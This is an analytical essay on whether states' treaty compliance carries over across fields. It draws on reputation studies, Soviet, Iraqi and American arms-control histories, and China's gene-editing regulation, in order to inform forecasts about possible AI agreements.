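Military disputes allow a more direct test of whether a reputation spreads, though for a different quality: resolve, or a state's willingness to risk war for what it wants. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) tested whether countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They used a dataset of 2,332 threats, displays of force and clashes between countries from 1816 to 2001. They coded a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and they had that reputation fade to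 zero over ten years.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade. This comparison allows for the two sides' strength, whether they were neighbours or allies, and how many disputes the target had recently been in. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the opponent to whom the country had yielded, the increase in risk fell from over 100 per cent to about 60 per cent, so countries that had only watched it yield seem to have drawn a conclusion from that too.

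The subject of the dispute made a larger difference. A country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else raised that risk far less, and the increase just missed statistical significance. Disputes over who should govern a country showed much the same pattern, but disputes over policy did not, possibly because that category is so mixed. Neighbours returning for more of the same land may account for some of the increase in territorial challenges.

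A change of leader made no detectable difference to the risk, which suggests that the reputation belonged to the country and not just to its leader. That supports using older records, though Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say the point needs more research.

Other scholars had concluded from case histories that such reputations hardly exist. Daryl Press found no sign that Nazi leaders in the 1930s or American officials in the Cold War predicted an opponent's behaviour from its earlier retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that he looked at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis begins, they argue, the past has already shaped leaders' views of what the opponent cares about, and leaders no longer mention it. This is a reasonable answer, but statistics can't show what leaders were thinking either. Countries that back down may also have weaknesses that their rivals can see but the data don't record,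 although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result held when they compared the same pairs of countries over time.

Backing down also differs from breaking a promise, since a country could yield in every border dispute and still keep every treaty it signed. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open whether reputations for honesty and reliability are as general as a reputation for backing down.

### A survey of Americans and South Koreans

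*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (Matthew Dale Kim, 2019) describes an experiment on treaties themselves, run in late 2016 through matching surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans. Everyone read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent monitor had found South Korea was keeping the treaty in its handling of captured North Korean special forces, while others read that the monitor had found South Korea was breaking it.

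Respondents then considered a proposed new treaty, also with a monitor. It covered prisoners of war again, the protection of historical artifacts and monuments in wartime, or tariffs on American exports. The Americans said how likely South Korea was to keep the treaty. The South Koreans said how likely they thought Americans would consider this, so their answers measure the reputation they believed their country had.

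Kim used four versions of the story. In one, South Korea had kept the first treaty and the new treaty was about artifacts. In the other three, it had broken the first treaty, and the new treaty was about prisoners, artifacts or tariffs. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale and Kim converted their answers to percentage points, so the results aren't probabilities that respondents stated themselves.

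The breach took 23.3 points off Americans' expectation that South Korea would keep the artifacts treaty, compared with the version in which it had kept its word. This is substantial carry-over to a different subject, though a related one, since both treaties concern conduct in war. The invented likelihood ratios for biotechnology and AI, which implied only modest carry-over, also gave a gap of about 24 points between a good record and a bad one. If the scale can be read as a probability, the Americans reacted about as strongly as modest carry-over would justify.

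Kim then compared the three versions in which South Korea had broken its word.

| Subject of the new treaty | Americans' own expectation | South Koreans' guess at Americans' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | Starting point | Starting point |
| Wartime artifacts | 4.7 points higher than for prisoners | 5.9 points higher than for prisoners |
| Tariffs | 10.0 points higher than for artifacts | No significant difference from artifacts (1.7 points) |

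In Kim's experiment, Americans trusted South Korea more when the new treaty's subject was less related to that of the treaty it had broken. Kim concludes that a breach has only a limited effect on Americans' trust in other fields, but his design cannot establish that. None of the participants asked about tariffs had been told that South Korea kept the first treaty, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the breach lowered trust on trade.

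If Americans would have trusted South Korea equally on all three subjects had it kept the treaty, a rough estimate is that the breach lowered their trust by 28 points on prisoners, 23.3 on artifacts and 13.3 on tariffs. More than four-fifths of the loss would then have carried over to artifacts and nearly half to tariffs, which is a lot given how unrelated tariffs are to torture.

Kim warns that the assumption may be wrong, because Americans may expect countries to keep tariff treaties more often than treaties about war. If that alone explains the 10 points, the breach damaged trust on tariffs as much as trust on artifacts, and South Korea's reputation is more general than the results first suggest.

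To check, Kim asked people to explain their answers and sorted the explanations by topic. Americans who read about a more distant treaty were more likely to say that the two issues were separate than that the new treaty would be easier to keep. One wrote that the treatment of North Korean prisoners "is unrelated". This supports Kim's reading that the distrust fades, although a few people gave the other explanation, and people are not always good at explaining their own judgements.

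South Koreans expected Americans to be less forgiving than Americans actually were. Their own country's breach lowered their estimate of American trust on artifacts by 12.6 points, and they expected about the same distrust on trade. "We already lost their trust," one of them wrote. Kim does not compare the 12.6 with the American figure of 23.3, because translation alone could explain the difference. He thinks people may press their government to keep treaties because they overestimate the damage a breach would do. That pressure would help hold a democracy to an AI agreement even if its partners would not extend their distrust to other fields, but only if the public cared about the agreement and heard about the breach.

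The two countries are also allies, so Americans may have excused the breach as a one-off. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer has argued that leaders are less forgiving towards adversaries, so a Chinese breach might do more damage to Americans' trust in other fields. Kim suggests repeating the experiment with an adversary. Another American survey experiment, *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, used China and Japan in a story about military build-ups. It found that breaking a commitment to peace makes later commitments less credible, but those were commitments of the same kind, not commitments in another field.

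### Whether the observers are right

All these studies measure what observers believe about a state or how they act on that belief, and none tests whether the belief is accurate. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often other countries challenged a state that had backed down, not how often that state backed down again. Kim invented both the breach and the new treaties, so the respondents' answers could not be right or wrong.

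Observers who made such inferences have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. The investors who took their money out of Peru were right to worry, as García's plan for the banks showed. Argentina's rulers were badly wrong in 1982. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe how the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia, where Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects, that Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands. Britain sent a task force and retook the islands, even though the precedents were close by most standards, since all three cases concerned what remained of the British Empire.

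A forecaster needs to know whether states that break one treaty go on to break others. Finding out requires comparing what the same government did under several agreements. Historians can now do this for the Soviet Union, which kept some of its arms-control treaties far better than others.

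## Arms-control histories of the Soviet Union, Iraq and the United States

In 1988, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union began destroying nuclear missiles in front of American inspectors, as the new Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required. That same year, Soviet scientists were developing smallpox and plague as weapons in laboratories that no foreign inspector had ever entered, although the Biological Weapons Convention had banned such work since 1975. Anyone who predicted the government's compliance with one treaty from its record on the other would have been badly wrong.

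### The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons

When Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, it wanted international inspectors to check sites that could make them. Gary Samore, who later worked on the problem in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, recounts in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty* (2021) that the Soviet Union supported the ban in 1971 only without the inspections. The United States and Britain agreed to drop them because they thought Soviet membership was essential.

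The Soviet government was meanwhile planning to break the ban. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that the Soviets decided to build a large programme, based on new genetic engineering techniques, at about the time President Nixon closed the American one. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, which openly made vaccines and medicines and secretly developed weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, later said it had more than 30,000 staff in the late 1980s, about half of everyone working on Soviet biological weapons. By his account, its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days of wartime production. Other scientists tried to make viruses and bacteria deadlier and harder to treat.

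In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian researchers found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory at the time of the leak.

American officials suspected a weapons accident early on, but Western governments were poorly placed to investigate. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that they had closed intelligence desks and lost their experts on biological weapons because they believed only nuclear weapons mattered. In 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous".

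Insiders exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. American and British leaders pressed Gorbachev in private, but the first public admission came in 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russia, acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Alibek left for the United States later that year.

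### The same government under nuclear treaties

Soviet conduct on nuclear weapons was better, though far from perfect. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews 35 years of American findings on the subject. Ford was a senior State Department official at the time, so this is one side's account, but it includes findings in Moscow's favour.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could expect to escape retaliation. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because one further inland could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. Washington refused to conclude new agreements on strategic weapons until Moscow dealt with the radar.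 In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was "a clear violation", and demolition began soon afterwards.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much better. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each side could send inspectors to count the other's missiles and watch their destruction. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

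American reports in the 1980s also raised the possibility that Soviet underground nuclear tests had exceeded 150 kilotons, the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974. Late in the decade the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites. According to Ford, the results showed that the Soviets had not been cheating.

| Agreement and year of signature | How others could check | Moscow's conduct |
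|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | Ran a very large secret programme |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | Built a banned radar, then admitted it and took it down |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Seismometers, later joint measurements | Kept to the limit on size, despite American suspicions |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | On-site inspections until 2001 | Destroyed its missiles, but Russia later developed a banned one |
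| START, 1991 (long-range nuclear weapons) | On-site inspections | Complied |

The Soviet biological record would have been a poor guide to the missile treaty signed while the programme was running, but it was a better guide to chemical weapons. In 1989 Moscow agreed to exchange data on chemical stocks with Washington while its chemists were secretly developing the novichok family of nerve agents. Chemical and biological weapons have more in common with each other than with missiles, including the ease of hiding them in civilian industry. This fits the earlier point that a close precedent is more useful than a distant one.

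### Inspection, military value and control

Inspection explains much of this pattern. Moscow cheated most where nobody could inspect, and it destroyed missiles on schedule in front of American inspectors. Ford dates the start of Russia's covert work on the missile banned by the INF treaty to the mid-2000s, after the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. But the Soviet Union also built the Krasnoyarsk radar where satellites could see it, and it respected the limit on tests before the Americans could measure its explosions accurately.

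Inspections don't always prevent cheating either. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a more thorough inspection system than most treaties, but Britain and the United States hold Russia responsible for a novichok attack in England in 2018. Russia denies responsibility. Routine inspections cover the sites members declare, and no member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice search of an undeclared site.

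It is also unclear whether the lack of inspectors tempted Moscow to cheat or whether Moscow kept them out because it already planned to cheat. In 1971, the Soviet Union was refusing on-site inspections for nuclear weapons too, including under treaties that it went on to keep fairly well. Its demand to drop inspections from the biological treaty therefore gave other governments little reason to single out biology, although it looks damning in hindsight.

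The military value of cheating is another possible explanation. A secret stock of germ weapons is more useful once a rival has destroyed its own, as the United States had. Keeping banned missiles would have been less advantageous, because the Americans would then have kept their Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Downs and Jones think states keep a treaty when its benefits exceed its burden, so they would expect this difference. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. If their superiors didn't believe it either, they would have thought the programme necessary.

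This explanation is too easy to supply after the event. According to Samore, Britain had given up its biological weapons programme because it thought such weapons were useless to a country protected by nuclear ones. If the Soviet Union had complied with the biological weapons treaty, historians could have explained its compliance the same way.

Different people also controlled the two kinds of weapon. The foreign ministry, the armed forces, the KGB, the arms industry and the Communist Party all helped prepare Soviet positions on nuclear treaties, so the officials who would have to answer American complaints had some say. Far fewer people knew about Biopreparat, and many of the diplomats who defended Soviet compliance were unaware of it. This secrecy probably made the programme harder to stop, but it can't be the only reason the programme continued, because Gorbachev knew about it by 1990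 at the latest and it still carried on.

In Ford's account, Moscow's compliance depended mostly on its relations with Washington. It cheated when it saw the United States as an adversary and behaved better when tensions eased. This account fits the Krasnoyarsk admission and Russia's worsening conduct since the 2000s. It doesn't fit Biopreparat, which the Soviet leadership founded during the détente of the early 1970s and kept going through the thaw of the late 1980s. It also doesn't fit Ford's own finding that Russia was still complying with its treaties on long-range nuclear weapons in 2020, years after it began breaking the INF treaty.

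Whichever of these explanations is right, the Soviet Union's record on one treaty helped predict its conduct on another mainly when the treaties were alike in the relevant way. An AI agreement might resemble the missile treaty if it limited large data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors can visit. It would be closer to the biological treaty if it banned research that a few people could do on computers they already had.

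### Iraq before 1991

Saddam Hussein's Iraq behaved badly in almost every weapons field at once. It used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the 1980s, although it had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans their use in war. It also tried to build a nuclear bomb while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It secretly produced biological weapons as well.

Iraq worked on uranium enrichment while it was under international inspection. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found all the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. But in practice their job was to check declared material, and the enrichment work took place in buildings they did not visit, some of them at Tuwaitha. One of Iraq's methods used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate out the type of uranium needed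 for a bomb. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people thought to look for them.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the country's defeat in 1991, when the United Nations Security Council gave them the right to search anywhere. An Iraqi engineer who had reached American forces described the calutrons, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. In September another team found documents about bomb design, and Iraqi troops held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days to try to get them back. The International Atomic Energy Agency later drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access to places a state has not declared. Unlike the searches in Iraq,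 it applies only to states that accept it.

Even with these powers, inspectors took longer to uncover the biological programme. They found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them in weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan that August. Samore puts the stock at 6,000 litres of anthrax spores and 12,000 litres of botulinum toxin, which Iraq had loaded into bombs, rockets and missile warheads. He calls this a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Iraq had only signed that treaty and did not ratify it until 1991, so the legal case is weaker than the one on nuclear weapons.

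Iraq's conduct with one kind of weapon was plainly a good guide to its conduct with others. A forecaster who knew about the chemical attacks would have been right to distrust Iraq's nuclear promises, while the clean inspection reports from Tuwaitha would have been misleading. But Hussein Kamel oversaw most of the weapons programmes, Saddam could order any of them, and fear of Iran and Israel was a motive for all. The programmes are therefore closer to one observation than to three, and they are better evidence of how one small group behaved than of whether states in general behave consistently across technologies.

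People who relied on the same record later reached the wrong conclusion. By 2003 the American and British governments were sure that Iraq still had banned weapons, partly because it had hidden so much before. American investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Saddam had stayed in power and had obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s, so his past was still good evidence of his intentions. But it was poor evidence of the weapons he had, because sanctions, bombing and years of inspection had changed what he could do.

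### What the United States gave up, rejected and left

The American record contains no known deception on the scale of Biopreparat, but it isn't simply a record of kept promises. It began in November 1969, when Nixon ended offensive work on biological weapons, which no treaty required him to do. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the destruction of the stocks to 1971 and 1972, before the convention came into force.

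How much restraint this took depends on what the weapons were worth. Davis says that biological weapons could be controlled and that the American programme had produced usable ones, contrary to the impression Nixon's announcement gave. If he is right, the United States gave up something of military value, though it still had its nuclear arsenal. Nixon was also under pressure over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* explains, and he continued to allow some use of tear gas there. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin despite the president's order to destroy such stocks.

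The United States was much less willing to accept outside inspections. During the 1990s, after the discoveries in Russia and Iraq, governments tried to negotiate a protocol adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Samore, who coordinated the American position, recalls that the Pentagon feared inspections would expose its secret defensive research, while the Commerce Department worried about drug companies' trade secrets. Germany and Japan raised similar objections, and China, Russia and Pakistan opposed nearly all on-site inspections. The Clinton administration proposed a weaker system in 1998. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it was too weak to catch cheats, and the talks collapsed.

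AI companies have trade secrets too, so they would probably make the same complaints to their governments about inspectors. The American position on verifying the biological treaty has since changed, however. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the Senate that the Trump administration wanted to start using AI for this verification soon.

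In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not claim it was illegal.

The United States destroyed its declared chemical weapons as it had promised, but late. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their declared stocks by 2007, or by 2012 at the latest with an extension. The last American plant finished in July 2023. Disputes over the safety of burning the weapons near people's homes caused much of the delay. Russia also missed the 2012 deadline but finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. Judged only on declared stocks, Russia did better than the United States, but the US government believes that Russia kept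 weapons it never declared.

These episodes would mean different things to a government negotiating with the United States over AI:

- A breach is doing what a treaty forbids while claiming its protection. Biopreparat is the clearest case, and the danger for a partner is that it goes on restraining itself without knowing that it has been cheated.
- Delay breaks a deadline, and sometimes the law, but partners can see it and plan around it. The late destruction of American chemical weapons suggests trouble with local politics and engineering, not bad faith.
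- Lawful withdrawal ends the obligation openly. Partners lose the agreement but get notice, six months in the case of the ABM Treaty.
- Rejecting a protocol breaks no promise, because a state has not yet made one. It does show which kinds of inspection the state will not accept.

The main risk for a treaty partner of the United States is that it will withdraw, which a count of broken treaties would not capture. The United States also withdrew from the INF treaty in 2019 and from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and DiNanno told senators that he would have opposed extending it even if its terms had allowed that. Withdrawal seems to recur from one arms treaty to another more consistently than cheating does, at least under Republican presidents,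 who made all three withdrawals. But two of the three followed what Washington regarded as Russian violations, so they are partly evidence about Russia.

### How Washington grades Russia and China

The U.S. State Department reports to Congress every year on whether countries keep their arms-control promises. The most recent edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), mainly covers 2024. It uses "violation" when the U.S. government has decided that a state broke a binding agreement, and "concern" when there is reason to suspect a violation but the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political promises that are not legally binding, it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance".

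| Subject | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Violation: has an offensive programme | Concern: military research on toxins, and no proof that it dismantled an old programme |
| Moratorium on nuclear tests (political promise) | Concern | Concern |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Concern about unannounced tests | Not a member |
| New START | Violation | Not a member |
| Vienna Document on sharing military information in Europe (political promise) | Not adhering | Not a participant |

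China looks better in this table partly because it has made fewer promises. It has never belonged to a treaty that let American inspectors count its nuclear missiles, so nobody knows how it would behave under one. The table therefore contains very little evidence of how China would behave under an AI agreement with inspections.

American findings on China's biological work have changed. According to NTI's *China Biological Overview*, the United States accused China in its 2005 report of keeping "some elements" of an offensive capability in violation of the treaty. In its 2014 report, it found that the available information did not establish any banned activity. In its 2025 report, it raised concerns again, citing research on marine toxins, and judged that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the treaty in 1984, so the last years of that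 programme would have breached it. China denies ever developing biological weapons.

The findings on Russia changed in the same way. Ford quotes the 2005 edition as judging that Russia still had an offensive biological programme and the 2010 edition as finding no sign that its research broke the treaty. The State Department now believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. New intelligence may justify these changes, but much of it is secret, so an outside reader cannot tell how much politics influenced them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for its charges.

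The United States also assesses itself, and found that it had complied with all its obligations in 2024. Its verdicts on Russia and China are those of a rival whose past accusations have been both right and wrong. In a 1984 report, the American government accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological programme. Moscow denied it, but Yeltsin later confirmed that the programme had existed. The same report accused the Soviets of helping to use toxins in war, a charge based partly on a "yellow rain" in South-East Asia that independent scientists later identified as bee droppings. Denials don't help much in telling true charges from false ones, because guilty and innocent governments both issue them.

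Russia has answered American charges with denials and accusations of its own. Ford records that it denied breaking the INF treaty. In October 2026 a Russian foreign ministry official told a United Nations committee that laboratories in Ukraine had developed components of biological weapons with Pentagon support and might still be doing so, according to *俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States says it supports foreign laboratories to help detect and prevent disease. When Russia asked the Security Council to investigate in 2022, only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

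Outsiders can learn little from some accusations, as a dispute over nuclear testing shows. In February 2026 DiNanno said that China had carried out secret nuclear explosions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never come into force. The alleged test took place in 2020, but the State Department's 2025 report did not mention it, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026) reports that an international monitoring body said it had detected no such event. The lack of a detection doesn't settle the matter, because DiNanno also claimed that China had hidden the test, and a small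 muffled explosion is hard to detect.

China called the US allegations "outright lies" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, according to an AFP story carried by Space War. Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat insisted his country had never violated the test-ban treaty. Forecasters who decide whether to count the alleged 2020 test as a breach therefore have to rely on the word of either China or its rival, the United States.

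### What three chosen histories cannot show

Three governments are too few to measure how well a record in one technology predicts conduct in another, and these three are not a random sample. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes are famous because they were enormous and because the Soviet collapse and Iraq's defeat in war opened them to outsiders. The sample leaves out states that cheated without being caught. It also leaves out the many states that joined the same treaties, had no interest in the weapons and complied fully, but whose compliance no one wrote a history of.

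Another choice of countries could have given a different impression. In South Africa, the apartheid government's biological record would have been a poor guide to its decision to give up nuclear weapons. It ran a secret chemical and biological programme, and Samore describes how it put anthrax in cigarettes and chocolates for use in assassinations. But it also built six nuclear bombs and voluntarily dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

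It is also unclear from these cases why Soviet conduct differed between the two treaties. The INF treaty had inspectors, required the United States to give up valuable missiles and came at a time of improving relations. The biological treaty had no inspectors and required the United States to give up nothing that it had not already given up. To learn which difference mattered, a researcher would need treaties that differ in only one of these ways, and hardly any exist.

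Finally, nearly all of this evidence concerns what governments did with their own weapons. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government that signed an AI agreement would also have to make its companies obey. Its ability to do so depends on how it treats laboratories and firms at home, and China has a much fuller record there than on arms treaties.

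## China's record in biotechnology and other hazardous fields

The best-known episode is the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, which Drexel and Kelley cite as a sign of China's appetite for risk. The experiment broke guidelines that China's science and health ministries had issued in 2003, which let researchers grow human embryos for up to 14 days but barred them from implanting edited ones. *Human Genome Editing After the “CRISPR Babies”* (Wang, Shang and Zhang, 2022) describes the sanctions for breaking them as mild and the enforcement as lax. In 2016 the health ministry told each medical institution to set up its own ethics committee. It did so through "measures", a type of regulation that, according to *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2022), tends to state principles and lack effective punishments.

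### From the experiment to the prison sentence

He Jiankui, an associate professor at a young university in Shenzhen, wanted to make children resistant to HIV by editing CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. According to the physicist Yangyang Cheng (2019), He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV by advertising free fertility treatment through an AIDS charity. The treatment would normally have cost about $36,000. More than 200 couples applied, and those who passed a first selection learned only then that gene editing was involved.

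The ethics approval form carried seven signatures from a private hospital, which later said they were forged. The experiment's entry in China's public trial registry dates from 8 November 2018, around the time the twins were born. The sociologist Joy Zhang and the philosopher Ruipeng Lei point out in the Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* that no authority reviewed the record He Jiankui submitted. If they mean the registry entry, a review would have come too late for the twins. The more serious gap was that nobody outside the hospital had to check the approval before the experiment began.

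When the news broke in late November, the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the births a "historic breakthrough" and then quickly deleted the article. That same day, 122 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and hundreds more signed their statement over the next few days, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*. He Jiankui then disclosed at a summit in Hong Kong that a second woman was pregnant with an edited embryo, according to The Hastings Center's *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure*.

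The science ministry imposed sanctions within days, and the university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* reports that many lawyers thought the charge stretched a law that did not mention gene editing and was mostly used to punish people who provided dangerous treatments. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* (Zhu and Moreno, 2022) reports that the three men are barred from working in assisted reproduction or applying for research funds.

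### What China changed

The legislature moved quickly. The Biosecurity Law of 2020 allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for banned biological research, or more if the offender profited, and can bar those responsible from the field for life. Since 1 March 2021 it has also been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The sentence is up to three years in serious cases and three to seven years in especially serious ones, and the law leaves judges to decide what counts as serious. Wang and colleagues note that the offence covers anyone, licensed doctor or not, so prosecutors would no longer need to charge such an experiment as illegal medical practice.

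New ethics measures followed in 2023. They cover universities and institutes that work with companies, as well as hospitals, and they penalise researchers who use one hospital's ethics review for work at another, as He Jiankui did. Institutions must also give their ethics committees enough money and staff. Zhang and Lei call this a substantial improvement but identify three gaps. The measures do not directly address privately funded research, they exempt some work on existing data and samples, and they still require scientists only to file a record of a study, which no one has to approve. Lei advised on the drafting, so she knows the measures well but is not a neutral judge of them.

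In 2024 the science ministry went further on germline editing, which alters eggs, sperm or embryos so that children inherit the change. In a guideline, it called all such clinical research "irresponsible and not permitted", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024).

China's newest rules, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), took effect on 1 May 2026. They allow only top-tier hospitals to test new biomedical technologies on people, and a hospital must file each trial with the national health authority within five working days of approving it. The authority must then have experts evaluate the trial, and must stop it if the experts find a major risk. This partly closes the third gap that Zhang and Lei identified, but the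 relevant article doesn't require a hospital to wait for the evaluation before treating anyone.

The regulation also helps the industry. *China's Order 818* (2026), a note by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that it lets some advanced therapies reach the market without being registered with the drug regulator. The Hong Kong Economic Journal commentary *China’s New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025) describes the aim as both a "powerful engine" and a "sensitive brake". A forecaster who counted the regulation only as a tightening would miss that it is also meant to promote the industry.

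### A child's death in Shanghai

A case from March 2025 shows how much the reforms had changed. Doctors in Shanghai injected gene editors into the spinal fluid of a six-year-old girl with a rare mutation that affected her development. She died within days. Her parents had paid the research team $860,000 to develop the treatment, according to Qiu's *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (2026). The hospital had approved the treatment before results showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys, and the consent form did not warn that she might die.

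The team published its laboratory work in Nature in February 2026 without mentioning her. The public learned of the death that July from an investigation by the journal Science and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks faulty research, which published the story as *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026). The hospital's ethics board had already concluded that the death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but the penalties were minor, according to KEYT, a California television station.

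After the publicity, the authorities imposed much harsher penalties. In November they dismissed the two lead researchers, barred them from government science projects for five years, and demoted or removed several others (The Straits Times, *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*, 2026). Two more deaths in Chinese trials of new therapies came to light over the summer, one of which had gone undisclosed for about 15 months.

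The girl died before the 2026 regulation took effect. It bars hospitals from charging research subjects and requires them to suspend a trial after a severe reaction and report to the national authority within five working days. The 2023 ethics measures were already in force, but they had strengthened the hospital committees while leaving the decision with them. A major hospital could still test such a therapy without the drug regulator's approval.

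### Two readings of the same facts

China failed to stop a dangerous experiment that its own rules prohibited, but it punished the scientist within 13 months and then rewrote several bodies of law. This supports a pessimistic view of how China enforces rules before harm occurs, and an optimistic view mostly of how it writes rules and punishes people afterwards.

Cheng had made the pessimistic case earlier in 2018, before news of the twins broke, in a Foreign Policy essay titled "China Will Always Be Bad at Bioethics". In her 2019 article she blames politics, not culture. She thinks Confucian ethics would be stricter than modern European ethics, because it treats the body as a gift from one's parents that one must not harm. She faults the government for treating science as a means to national greatness, rewarding speed and publicity, and courting scientists trained abroad without examining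 their work closely. State television had run a flattering report on He Jiankui's gene-sequencing company a year before the scandal.

Her strongest point is that a government that monitors its citizens so closely could have known what was happening in a fertility clinic if it had wanted to. The Communist Party has a branch in every school and hospital, she writes, while ethics committees are optional and often approve whatever comes before them. This explanation would apply to AI better than one that blames a single reckless scientist, because China's leaders also treat AI as a matter of national greatness. But it implies that the government would watch AI closely if it thought AI threatened its power.

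The bioethicists Nie and Pickering replied to her in The Hastings Center's *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 2*, which questions treating China as the "radical other" of the West. He Jiankui had trained at Rice and Stanford, and several American colleagues had known or suspected what he was planning. His former supervisor at Rice told reporters that he himself had been present when the parents gave consent. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely says in Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment. That suggests the skill was common, but it doesn't answer Cheng's question of why the scientist who did the experiment worked in Shenzhen.

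Other scholars see real reform. The three Chinese bioethicists in Issues in Science and Technology welcomed draft rules with explicit penalties, because the earlier rules had none. Zhang and Lei also describe pressure from outside the government. In February 2023 they held a public meeting where He Jiankui refused to answer questions about his new plan to treat a muscle disease. Chinese newspapers then challenged him on that plan for the first time, and he stopped advertising to patients online. But Zhang and Lei say academics rarely discuss the original scandal because it is politically sensitive.

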